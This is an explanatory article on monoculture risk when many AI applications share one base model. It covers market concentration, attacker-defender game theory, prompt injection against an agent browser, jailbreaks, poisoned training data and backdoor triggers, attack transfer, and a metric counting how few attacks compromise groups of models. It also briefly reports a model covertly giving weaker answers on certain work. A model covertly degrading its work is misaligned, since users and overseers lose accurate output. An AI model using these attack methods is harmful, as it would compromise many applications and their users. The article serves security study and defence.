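# Monoculture risk when many applications share one base model

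## Base models, applications and the basic terms of game theory

Monoculture risk is the danger that one flaw exposes many systems at once because they share a component. In artificial intelligence, that component is usually a base model, a large trained model on which other developers build their own products. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Few firms have the data, computing power and expertise to train a base model, so a firm that wants a customer-service assistant or a research tool normally starts from someone else's. The product it builds for users is an application. If a thousand applications use one base model, an attacker who learns how to make that model ignore its instructions may have learned something about all thousand. How much depends on how each application uses the model and what its developer has built around it.

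### Building on a base model

A trained model is in practice a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Most businesses never hold them and instead call the model over an interface, which *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes as the most common way for enterprises to adopt these systems. The firm's software sends text over the internet to a model hosted by a provider, and the provider's computers return a response for use in the firm's own application. The firm pays by the token, which is a word or a piece of one.

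Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone can download such an open-weight model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Two lighter kinds of adaptation are also common. An adapter is a small set of extra weights added to an unchanged base, and a quantized copy stores the same weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these lines of descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public model repository. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models had 146 descendants there over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from it, of which five were fine-tunes and the rest were quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own. A developer who uses a model several generations removed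 from IBM's may never have dealt with IBM.

Distillation doesn't require access to a model's weights. A developer collects the outputs of a large model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to produce similar ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. The Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models, and hobbyists and small groups have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Distillation can complicate a model's ancestry. A Qwen model trained on R1's outputs got its starting weights from Alibaba and part of its behaviour from DeepSeek, and it could in principle have picked up flaws from both.

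### Who can repair what

Everything that a developer adds around the base model is the application layer: instructions, filters, tools, permissions and any fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning sits awkwardly here, since it changes the weights themselves. It belongs to the layer because the application's developer does it and can undo it.)

HubSpot's Breeze agents, which automate office work, show that an application can involve several companies. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models. HubSpot supplies prompt templates and a protective layer called PurpleLlama. The business that buys Breeze fills in the templates and decides which actions need a person's approval. HubSpot cannot foresee every way its customers will use the product, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. OpenAI's own ChatGPT Agent involves fewer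 parties, because OpenAI controls both the model and most of the layer around it.

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its operator forbids. An exploit is a working way to do this, and a patch is a change that removes the vulnerability or stops the exploit from working. For example, Perplexity's browser Comet has an AI agent that acts on the user's behalf. According to Staufer and colleagues, security researchers found in 2025 that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. The vulnerability is the failure to separate text the agent should read from instructions it should follow, and the exploit is a page whose wording makes the agent confuse the two. One could patch the model, by training it to resist such text, or the application layer, for instance by removing the agent's permission to send data elsewhere.

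Who can make each of these repairs depends on how the application uses the model. If the application calls the model through an interface, only the model's developer can change the weights, but one change reaches every application that calls the updated version. The application's developer can add a filter or remove a tool, but must otherwise wait for the model's developer. If the application runs a fine-tuned copy, the original developer can publish corrected weights but cannot alter copies on other people's machines. Each holder must either repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base or train the flaw out of their own copy. Repairing a teacher model does not change students already distilled from it.

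A patch also protects only those who adopt it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of requests to hosted open-weight models, found older and newer versions in use at the same time, and suggests that customers' existing integrations influence what they keep using.

A monoculture is a population of systems that share one component and therefore its flaws. The word comes from farming. In 2003, Daniel Geer and colleagues applied the idea to computer networks running identical software. Few real populations are pure monocultures, so the practical question is what share of applications depend on the same model.

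### How concentrated the choice of base model is

Nobody has a complete count of applications and the base models they use. Researchers count what is publicly visible, and their results vary considerably with the unit they count.

Agents are applications that use tools to carry out tasks with limited supervision. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025 and found that almost all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. The exceptions were mostly from Chinese developers with their own models. Nine of the 30 explicitly let users choose among providers, but this reduces the dependence only somewhat because the choice is among the same few families. The sample is small and favours well-known products from large companies, so it does not show which models the thousands of minor applications use.

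For open-weight models, the best evidence is the record of which models people build on. Hugging Face asks uploaders to name the parent of an adapted model, and Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used those labels to calculate each family's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The 69% covers a single month, when a new Qwen generation came out. Lambert and Brand more cautiously put the share of this one company's models since May 2025 at 40% or more.

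This share covers a whole family of models. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 members of very different sizes, and a flaw in one may not exist in another. The family's share is therefore better read as an upper limit on how many of these adaptations depend on any single set of weights.

Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percentage points. It reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equally large suppliers that would produce the same value, so an index of 2,500 corresponds to four. Qwen's 69% share alone contributes 4,761 points.

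Usage is much more evenly distributed. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds that usage of frontier models is spread over a dozen providers, with a concentration index near 1,150. This is equivalent to about nine equal providers and well below 1,800, the level at which United States agencies call a market highly concentrated. It is the strongest evidence against describing the whole field as a monoculture. Still, with nine equal providers, a flaw in the models of any one of them would affect a ninth of all usage.

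Several of the usage studies use data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models from many companies through a single interface. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), written by employees of OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that closed models from outside China handled about 70% of tokens on average over the year to November 2025. Open-weight models had reached roughly a third of tokens by the end of that period. Two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of open-weight tokens in late 2024, but a year later no model had more than a quarter.

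*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that by April 2026, open models accounted for 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 15% of the money spent. It also finds that the market is consolidating when weighted by dollars, with concentration among the firms that create models rising by 72%. Neither tokens nor dollars measure the number of applications, because a single busy coding tool can account for more of both than hundreds of small products combined.

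It is also disputed how well OpenRouter's data represents model use elsewhere. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered this data but preferred Hugging Face downloads, arguing that OpenRouter has a limited range of users and models and leans towards models that lack an interface elsewhere. In their download data, which covers 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022. The three companies' share then shrank as independent developers and online communities gained ground, and by 2025 downloads may have been starting to concentrate again, around DeepSeek and Qwen.

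Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use. Automated test systems fetch the same small model again and again, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people counts once, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge. Ranking models by uploader can also make a population look more varied than it is, because some uploaders repackage other developers' models. In the data of Longpre and colleagues, lmstudio-community, a group that republishes models in convenient formats, had the largest share of downloads (16.4%) among models created in the year to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues also calculate shares that credit each download to the original base model.

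Demirer and colleagues also examine individual firms, using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud as well as from OpenRouter. In any given month, more than half of firms use a single model. Most of those that use several put over 90% of their usage on one, which the researchers take as a sign of experimenting rather than of keeping a second supplier. So a market with many providers can consist largely of firms that each depend on one. However, the leading model usually keeps its place for only a few months, so the shared component keeps changing, and an exploit that depends on one model's peculiarities may lose much of its reach when customers move on.

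### A game between an attacker and a defender

Concentration describes how many systems share a flaw, but not where an attacker will strike or where a defender should spend a limited budget. Those two decisions depend on each other, and game theory is the mathematics of such decisions. A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player gains, the other loses.

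Suppose an attacker can strike one of two sites and a defender can guard only one. Striking site A gains the attacker 4 if it is unguarded, and striking site B gains 1 if it is unguarded. Striking a guarded site gains nothing. Both sides choose at the same time. The table shows the attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss.

| | Defender guards A | Defender guards B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker strikes A | 0 | 4 |
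| Attacker strikes B | 1 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. If the defender always guards A, the attacker goes to B and collects 1. The defender would then rather guard B, but then the attacker goes to A and collects 4, so the defender has reason to move back. The solution is a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities.

Let the defender guard A with probability $p$. An attack on A succeeds when the guard is at B, so it gains $4(1-p)$ on average, and an attack on B gains $1 \times p$. If the two differ, the attacker simply picks the larger. The defender therefore keeps the larger of the two as small as possible by making them equal:

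$$4(1-p) = p, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 0.8.$$

Either attack is then worth 0.8 on average. The defender has done better than by always guarding A, which would have cost 1.

The attacker can reason in the same way. Suppose the attacker strikes A with probability $q$. A defender who guards A loses $1 \times (1-q)$ on average, and one who guards B loses $4q$. These losses are equal when $q = 0.2$, and the average loss is then again 0.8 whichever target the defender guards.

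This pair of strategies is an equilibrium, meaning neither player gains by departing from it alone. The attacker's expected gain when both play it, 0.8, is the value of the game. A defender who guards A four times in five loses no more than 0.8 on average against any attacker, and an attacker who strikes A one time in five gains at least 0.8 on average against any defender. These figures are averages, and a single round yields 0, 1 or 4. The game is also assumed to be zero-sum, so the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. That assumption may fail in practice, since a thief may sell stolen records for far less than the theft costs the company. The same terms apply to games with several states, in which today's actions affect tomorrow's position.

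The attacker goes for the better prize, A, only one time in five because the defender also knows A is the better prize and guards it most of the time. If the attacker struck A half the time, the defender's best reply would be to guard A always, and the attacker would win only B's prize in the other half of the rounds, an average of 0.5. The defender will sometimes leave A open only if the attacker rarely strikes it. At $q = 0.2$ the amounts at stake are equal, 0.2 times 4 at A and 0.8 times 1 at B, so the defender has no reason to favour either site.

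For prizes $a$ at A and $b$ at B, the same steps show that the defender guards A with probability $a/(a+b)$, the attacker strikes A with probability $b/(a+b)$, and the value is $ab/(a+b)$. If the prize at A rises from 4 to 9 while the prize at B stays at 1, the attacker strikes A even less often, one time in ten, and the value rises from 0.8 to 0.9. The value can never exceed 1, however large the prize at A, because a defender who always guards A can lose only the prize at B.

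## How a flaw in a base model reaches the applications built on it

Two applications have a correlated vulnerability when the compromise of one makes the compromise of the other more likely, because both share a cause. To state this exactly, let $A$ be the event that an attacker compromises the first application within some period, say a month, and let $B$ be the same event for the second. The vulnerability is correlated if the shared cause makes

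$$P(A \text{ and } B) > P(A) \times P(B).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that both applications would fall if they fell independently. The inequality also implies that $P(B \mid A)$, the probability of $B$ given $A$, is greater than $P(B)$, so the second application is more likely to fall if the first has fallen.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Two companies build assistants on one base model, and each month there is a 10% chance that someone finds a working exploit against that model. If someone does, each assistant has a 50% chance of falling, depending on whether its own application layer stops the exploit. If nobody does, each still has a 2% chance of falling through some fault of its own. The risk to one assistant is

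$$0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.02 = 0.068,$$

and the risk that both fall is

$$0.1 \times 0.5^2 + 0.9 \times 0.02^2 \approx 0.025.$$

Two unrelated assistants, each with the same 6.8% risk of being compromised, would both be compromised with probability $0.068^2$, or about 0.0046. Sharing a base model makes this roughly five and a half times as likely. Learning that one assistant has been compromised then raises the estimated risk for the other from 6.8% to 37%. The risks are dependent because we don't know whether an exploit exists. Once we know that one does, each assistant's risk is 50%, and learning that one has been compromised doesn't change the estimate for the other.

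Better application layers weaken the link between the two assistants' failures. If each assistant had only a 10% chance of falling to an exploit against the base, news that one was compromised would raise the estimated chance that the other was too from about 3% to 5%. However, this assumes that the two layers succeed or fail independently. If both companies buy the same filter, which stops the exploit either for both or for neither, and the exploit has the original 50% chance of getting through, the estimate rises from 7% to 74%.

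Contagion, in which one compromised application attacks another, can produce the same inequality by a different mechanism. For example, an attacker might take over one company's assistant and use it to send malicious messages to a second company's assistant. Cutting every connection between the applications would stop contagion, but a correlated vulnerability would remain because the attacker could still approach each application directly. Similarly, cleaning up the first assistant ends its attacks on the second but doesn't fix a flaw in the second's own base model. The two mechanisms can also work together, since a malicious message passed between applications will spread further if they all run on a model that follows its instructions.

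### Inputs that the model handles wrongly

A flaw in a base model reaches applications most directly when the model is vulnerable to certain inputs. Some text leads the model to do what its operator forbids, and because the applications pass text to the model, an attacker can try the same text on each of them.

The application layer can block much of this by screening the model's inputs and outputs, withholding tools, or requiring a person to approve risky actions. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers, programs that detect sensitive requests, and it blocks or redirects requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. AWS (2026), which sells access to Fable 5, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 as the same model without those classifiers. An attacker could therefore be able to exploit a weakness in the shared weights through Mythos 5 but not through Fable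 5.

A filter stops only what it recognises, and the weakness stays in the model's weights. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own teams, two governments and several outside organisations tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours before release. No tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of requests. Anthropic still expects that someone eventually will, and suspects that no provider can currently prevent every jailbreak. It thinks narrow jailbreaks, which work only in specific circumstances, are possible against every safeguard in the industry. A narrow jailbreak endangers the few applications whose work fits those circumstances, while a universal one could endanger nearly every application that relies on the model's own safeguards.

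Sharing a base model can also make attacks easier to detect, because the provider can examine requests from many applications together. Some attacks are visible only this way, which is why Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days. If an attacker spreads attempts over fifty products, each developer sees only their own traffic and could easily miss the attack, but a provider that serves all fifty might notice it.

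### Poisoned training data and hidden triggers

Base models learn from enormous collections of text and images, much of it from the open web. Someone who can add material to this data can influence what the model learns, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can create a backdoor: the model behaves normally until it receives a particular input, called a trigger, and then does what the attacker trained it to do. The attacker doesn't need to search for a weakness and can use the trigger against any application that passes it on to the model.

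Applications that call the unmodified model all inherit the trigger, because they use the same weights. Fine-tuned copies are less certain to inherit it. *On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024), a position paper about flaws that pass from training data to products, cites a figure of about 50% from a 2022 study by Zhang and colleagues. However, the paper gives that figure two different meanings. In one place it is the probability that a fine-tuned model inherits vulnerabilities from its base, and in another it is the share of vulnerabilities that pass on, given as "at least 50%". Because of this ambiguity, and because the study is older than the models now in use, the figure is best taken as a sign that fine-tuning often fails to remove a trigger. Even that would be serious, since if half of a thousand fine-tuned copies kept a trigger, its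 author would have five hundred targets.

Application developers have fewer defences against a hidden trigger in the base model than against an ordinary weakness. They can limit the damage by restricting permissions, since a model without permission to send money cannot send it, whatever the trigger. They can also filter out a known trigger, but they cannot easily find an unknown one, because routine tests are unlikely to contain the right input. Fine-tuning may make the search harder. Chen and colleagues warn that it can superficially conceal the effects of bad training data.

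The problem is also hard to fix at its source. Chen and colleagues consider it technically impossible to find and remove every bad sample from collections of this size, and they note that the developers of GPT-4 and Gemini don't publish their training data.

Applications with different base models can also share a flaw if those models were trained on the same data. The image collection LAION-5B contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse, and Chen and colleagues cite reports that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on it, produced similar material. This did not require an attack. Developers of many other models also used LAION-5B, so counting base models can understate how many applications share a cause of failure.

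### Changes and withdrawals by the provider

Even without an attacker, a provider can make applications fail together by changing or withdrawing the model they share. If a provider has a 2% chance of withdrawing a model in a given year, two applications that depend on it and have no substitute have a 2% chance of both failing. If they depended on separate providers, each with an independent 2% risk of withdrawal, the chance of both failing would be 0.04%.

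Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 is a recent example. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and developers could use it through Anthropic or through cloud companies. Infobae's *Microsoft prohíbe el uso de Claude Fable a sus empleados* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among those companies. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

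The order did not cover American citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. By 9:59 p.m., within five hours of the order, software that developers had built on either model was getting error messages, according to *Grounded*, in the newsletter aicentral.

The effect on a product depended on how it used Fable 5. *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report from am.ee, says Anthropic told developers that new sessions in its own products would run on the user's default model or on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Sessions already open on Fable 5 would end in an error. Requests to Fable 5 from other companies' software through the API would also fail, and Anthropic advised those developers to switch to a different model.

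The failures extended to intermediaries, so developers lost the model whether they bought it from Amazon or through Netlify. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud service told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026) records a report from Netlify, a web-hosting company whose gateway forwards developers' requests to AI models, that calls to Fable 5 were failing. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Foundry and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, also lost the model at once.

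The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day, after nearly three weeks. Anthropic's own platform got it back first, and the cloud companies were to follow "as quickly as possible", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Anthropic understood that the government issued the order because it had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, which connects the suspension with the first route. The company reviewed a demonstration, called the technique narrow, and said that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without any jailbreak. The government's letter gave no details, so this is only Anthropic's account. If it is accurate, the government's response to a weakness that had led to no known harm disabled every application that depended on the model.

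A developer can prepare for a withdrawal by keeping a second model ready. In June, a developer who had done this would have had to rewrite some instructions and perhaps accept weaker answers. Opus 4.8 was an adequate substitute only because the order named two models. If the order had covered the whole company, developers would have needed a second provider, and Demirer and colleagues' data suggest that few firms regularly use one. A developer who runs open weights on their own machines is safe from this kind of withdrawal, since nobody can switch off the copy remotely.

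Less drastic changes can be harder to notice. According to aicentral, Anthropic set Fable 5 at launch to give deliberately weaker answers, without telling the user, when it classified a request as work on developing frontier models. After complaints, the company apologised and made such interventions visible. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) reports that when the model returned in July, some routine work, including coding and debugging, went to Opus 4.8 instead. An application could therefore keep requesting Fable 5 but get some answers from a model with different weaknesses, and its developer might never have tested the filters against those weaknesses.

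The terms of service can also change, and filters don't help with that. Infobae, citing The Verge, reports that Microsoft temporarily blocked Fable 5 for its own employees because its lawyers were concerned about the 30-day data retention. Ordinary faults can also affect applications. On 21 July, a problem with Fable 5 affected both Anthropic's developer interface and its own products, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), and the company resolved it in under an hour. GitHub Copilot had degraded access to the model on 30 July and 1 August. GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributes the first incident to its upstream provider, and GitHub's *Incident with Copilot AI Model Providers* (2026) does the same for the second.

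### How often models make the same mistakes

When a base model is withdrawn, the common cause of the failures is obvious, but it is much less clear how often two models that share a base, or merely resemble each other, go wrong on the same input. Researchers have mostly studied this through errors, meaning wrong answers to questions with a known right answer. An error is not necessarily an exploitable flaw. For example, an attacker gains nothing when a model gives the wrong date for a battle.

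In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) come closest to testing a shared base model. They fine-tuned eight pre-trained image models on each of four sets of pictures, such as satellite photographs and handwritten digits, and eight language models on each of four sets of short texts. They recorded each resulting model's error rate, then checked whether error rates on different tasks rose and fell together as the base model changed.

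Models built on the two VGG image networks made fewer errors than models built on two ResNet networks in all four image tasks. Among the text tasks, errors on the two financial tasks and the emotion task rose and fell together, while errors in sorting news articles by topic followed the others less closely.

The study shows that the quality of a base model carries over to what people build on it, but not that two products fail on the same input, because each task had its own inputs. Two models that are each wrong 10% of the time may never be wrong on the same input. Any correlation between error rates also rests on only eight data points, one for each base model of a given kind. The study measures average errors and doesn't measure exploitable flaws.

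*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on identical inputs, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. One, from Hugging Face, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. The other, from Stanford's Helm project, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions. Accurate models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

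| Collection | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Common ancestry explains part of why models make the same mistakes. In the Hugging Face data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture, with other characteristics equal. A shared architecture is only a rough proxy for a shared base model, because developers can train different weights on one design. In the Helm data, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while agreement was about 13.5 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. A buyer who chooses two excellent models from competing companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

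The most striking pair was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Two Llama models, one of them apparently a version of the other with vision added, gave the same answer on 97% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between the Google and Writer models, so a developer could have picked them as independent alternatives and gained almost no protection against shared errors.

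Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random and independently, only 0.3% of applicants ($0.75^{20}$) would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank real résumés, about 20% got none, because the models tended to reject the same applicants. This overlap doesn't come only from shared mistakes, since 20 perfect judges would also reject the same unsuitable applicants.

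*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models in its sample failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. If each model had failed a random 80% of the questions, far more than a good model would, only about three questions would have been failed by all 37. But this overlap doesn't by itself show that the models share a flaw, because every model will fail a question that is very hard or has a wrong answer key. Better evidence of similarity is that on some of these questions, all the models chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

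A measure from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, handles the effect of accuracy differently. It builds on an older formula called error consistency,

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.82$. If the observed share is 0.91, then $k = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$, which means that the models have half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Goel and colleagues refined the formula so that two different wrong answers no longer count as agreement, and so that it takes account of how much probability each model gives to each option.

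They applied this measure to 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. Because the comparison excluded pairs from the same developer, it does not measure how much a shared base adds to the similarity. It suggests that a market with many developers can still have common blind spots, although these too are errors rather than exploits.

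A base model's flaws can go unnoticed when an application uses a similar model to check its output. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, and every judge gave higher scores to models similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate by ten percentage points. A developer who uses a Qwen filter to guard a Qwen application may have the same problem. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer about groups of AI agents, adds that such failures are hard to spot because several agents making the same mistake look like agents confirming a correct answer.

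In mid-2025, Gradient Institute considered this kind of collective failure largely theoretical. The main evidence it has cited since is Kim and colleagues' study of wrong answers, which does not establish how far the pattern extends to attacks. Test questions are also a poor substitute for an attacker, who would look for a single unusual input that defeats every model. Such an input could exist even if the models' average agreement on thousands of ordinary questions were low.

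An attack prepared against one model can also work against another, which is called transfer. Attacks that defeat a model's safeguards transfer more readily between models that are more similar. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, often breaks an attack that worked on the base model. An application that calls the unmodified base model lacks this protection, because an attacker can prepare the attack on that same model. But fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on as few as ten examples had this effect, and harmless examples could have it too. A fine-tuned model may therefore resist an attack that works on related models and still be easier to attack in some other way.

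## Counting the attacks needed to compromise a group of models

Security tests of language models usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets past a model's safeguards. Testers calculate it one model at a time, so it doesn't measure whether the same input works on several models. Suppose they test one harmful request on two groups of five models and, for each of the ten models, find some wording that breaks it. Attacks succeed against every model in both groups, but in the first group one wording breaks four models and another breaks the fifth, while in the second each wording breaks only one. An attacker who wants to break four of the five models needs one wording for the first group and four for the second.

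A transfer rate, the share of other models to which an attack transfers, would distinguish these two groups, but it can fail to distinguish others. In a 3+3 group, six models form two clusters of three, and an attack on any model also works on the other two in its cluster but on no model outside it. In a 4+1+1 group, four models form one such cluster, and no attack transfers to or from the other two. With six models there are 30 possible transfers from one model to another, and 12 of them succeed in each group, so the average transfer rate is 40% in both. Yet breaking all six models takes two attacks in the 3+3 group and three in the 4+1+1 group, while breaking just four takes two attacks in the first and only one in the second.

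### The definition of SAR

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues count the attacks directly. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), is the smallest number of distinct attacks that compromises a given share of a group of models, divided by the size of the group. Take $M$ models and one harmful request. Let $T$ be the set of inputs the attacker may use, for instance every version of the request with up to 30 tokens added. For each input $x$ in $T$, let $C(x)$ be the set of models that it compromises. Then

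$$\text{SAR}_{1-\delta} = \frac{1}{M} \min_{V \subseteq T} \left\{ |V| : \frac{1}{M} \left| \bigcup_{x \in V} C(x) \right| \geq 1-\delta \right\}.$$

Here $V$ is a set of inputs, $|V|$ is its size, and the union is the set of models that at least one of those inputs breaks. The attacker may miss a share $\delta$ of the models, so $1-\delta$ is the coverage level. At 80% coverage, SAR is $1/5 = 0.2$ for the group in which one input breaks four models and $4/5 = 0.8$ for the group in which each input breaks one. At full coverage, the values are 0.4 and 1.

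If no collection of inputs reaches the required coverage, SAR is 1 by definition. When the required coverage is every model, a SAR of 1 can therefore mean either that each model needs its own attack or that at least one model resists all of them. If at least one attack is needed, the lowest possible SAR for a group of $M$ models is $1/M$, which is 0.2 for five models and 0.001 for a thousand, so comparisons between groups of different sizes need care.

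Network security has had similar measures for longer. One is k-zero day safety, from Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, which is the number of unknown vulnerabilities an attacker would need in order to compromise a given asset. Another is a ratio from *Modeling Network Diversity for Evaluating the Robustness of Networks against Zero-Day Attacks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2014). It is the smallest number of distinct services an attacker must exploit, divided by the smallest number of steps to the target. In the paper's example, the shortest route has three steps, but two of them go through the same kind of web service, so the ratio is 2/3. The repeated service counts only once because attackers can reuse their code, tools and skills.

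SAR counts inputs rather than effort. If one automated tool can write a tailored input for each of a thousand targets, SAR may be close to 1, and the thousandth success may still take the attacker very little effort.

### Estimating the number of attacks

Finding the smallest collection of inputs is a case of the standard set-cover problem in computer science, which is to choose, from a given stock of sets, the fewest that together contain every item on a list. Here the items are the models, and each input corresponds to the set of models it breaks. At coverage levels below 100%, the chosen sets may leave some models out. No known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The problem is harder still with language models because the sets aren't known in advance, and testers learn which models an input breaks only by trying it.

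Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy procedure. They search for one input that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and search again on the rest until they reach the required coverage. If a search against all the remaining models breaks none, they attack one model by itself and drop it if that fails too.

The greedy procedure can use more attacks than necessary. Suppose only three inputs work on a group of six models: the first breaks models 1, 2 and 3, the second breaks 4, 5 and 6, and the third breaks 1, 2, 4 and 5. The procedure picks the third input first because it breaks the most models, and then needs both of the others to break models 3 and 6. The first two inputs alone would have broken all six models.

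There is a limit to the waste. Let $k^*$ be the true smallest number of inputs, $\hat{k}$ the number the procedure uses, and $\tau$ the number of models the attacker must break. Suppose every search finds an input that breaks at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the number of remaining models that the best possible input would break. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove that

$$k^* \leq \hat{k} \leq \left(1 + \frac{\ln \tau}{\alpha}\right) k^*.$$

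For six models, full coverage and a perfect search ($\alpha = 1$), the factor is about 2.8, so if two inputs would suffice, the procedure uses at most five. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the factor is about 4.6 and the limit rises to nine inputs. That limit is no help, because the procedure never uses more than one input per model, or six in total. Nobody can observe $\alpha$ in practice. An efficient attack that guaranteed any positive $\alpha$ would always find a breaking input when one exists, a problem computer scientists consider intractable in general.

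The estimate is an upper bound on SAR, the true minimum, because the inputs found do break the required share of models. A stronger attack might need fewer inputs. The estimate therefore depends on the attack as well as the models, and it can fall after fine-tuning simply because the attack suits the new models better. The bound also relies on correctly identifying which models have failed. An automated classifier does this in the language-model tests, and if it mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, the estimate can be too low.

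### Results for digit classifiers and language models

The first experiments used three groups of 20 small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Networks in the low-diversity group had the same design, training images and training method, but different random starting values. The medium-diversity group also varied the training images and method, and the high-diversity group varied the design as well. An attack could alter each pixel by a limited amount, and a network counted as compromised if its answer changed. With a limit of 5% of the range from black to white, SAR was much higher in the high-diversity group than in the other two, and it stayed higher at looser limits. The high-diversity group was also the most accurate, at 99.2% against about 98% for the others. Its networks may have been harder to break individually, which would also raise SAR.

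For the shared-teacher experiment, the researchers took 20 networks from the high-diversity group and trained each further on the same 240,000 digit images, labeled by a single teacher network. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell substantially, while the attack success rate on individual networks barely changed. The shared images, and not only the shared teacher, could have caused this drop. The teacher was right on 99.5% of standard test images, so its labels were probably close to the correct ones. Training on the same images with the correct labels might have had much the same effect, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

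The language-model experiments have the same form. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues estimated SAR for a group of models, again after training each model on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and a third time after further training on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. They did this for two groups, one with five Qwen models and a Llama model, and the other with eight models from five developers. The table gives the mean number of attacks per harmful request, which is SAR multiplied by the size of the group.

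| Distillation so far | Six models: to break all | Six models: to break half | Eight models: to break all | Eight models: to break half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.258 | 1.22 | 5.408 | 2.04 |
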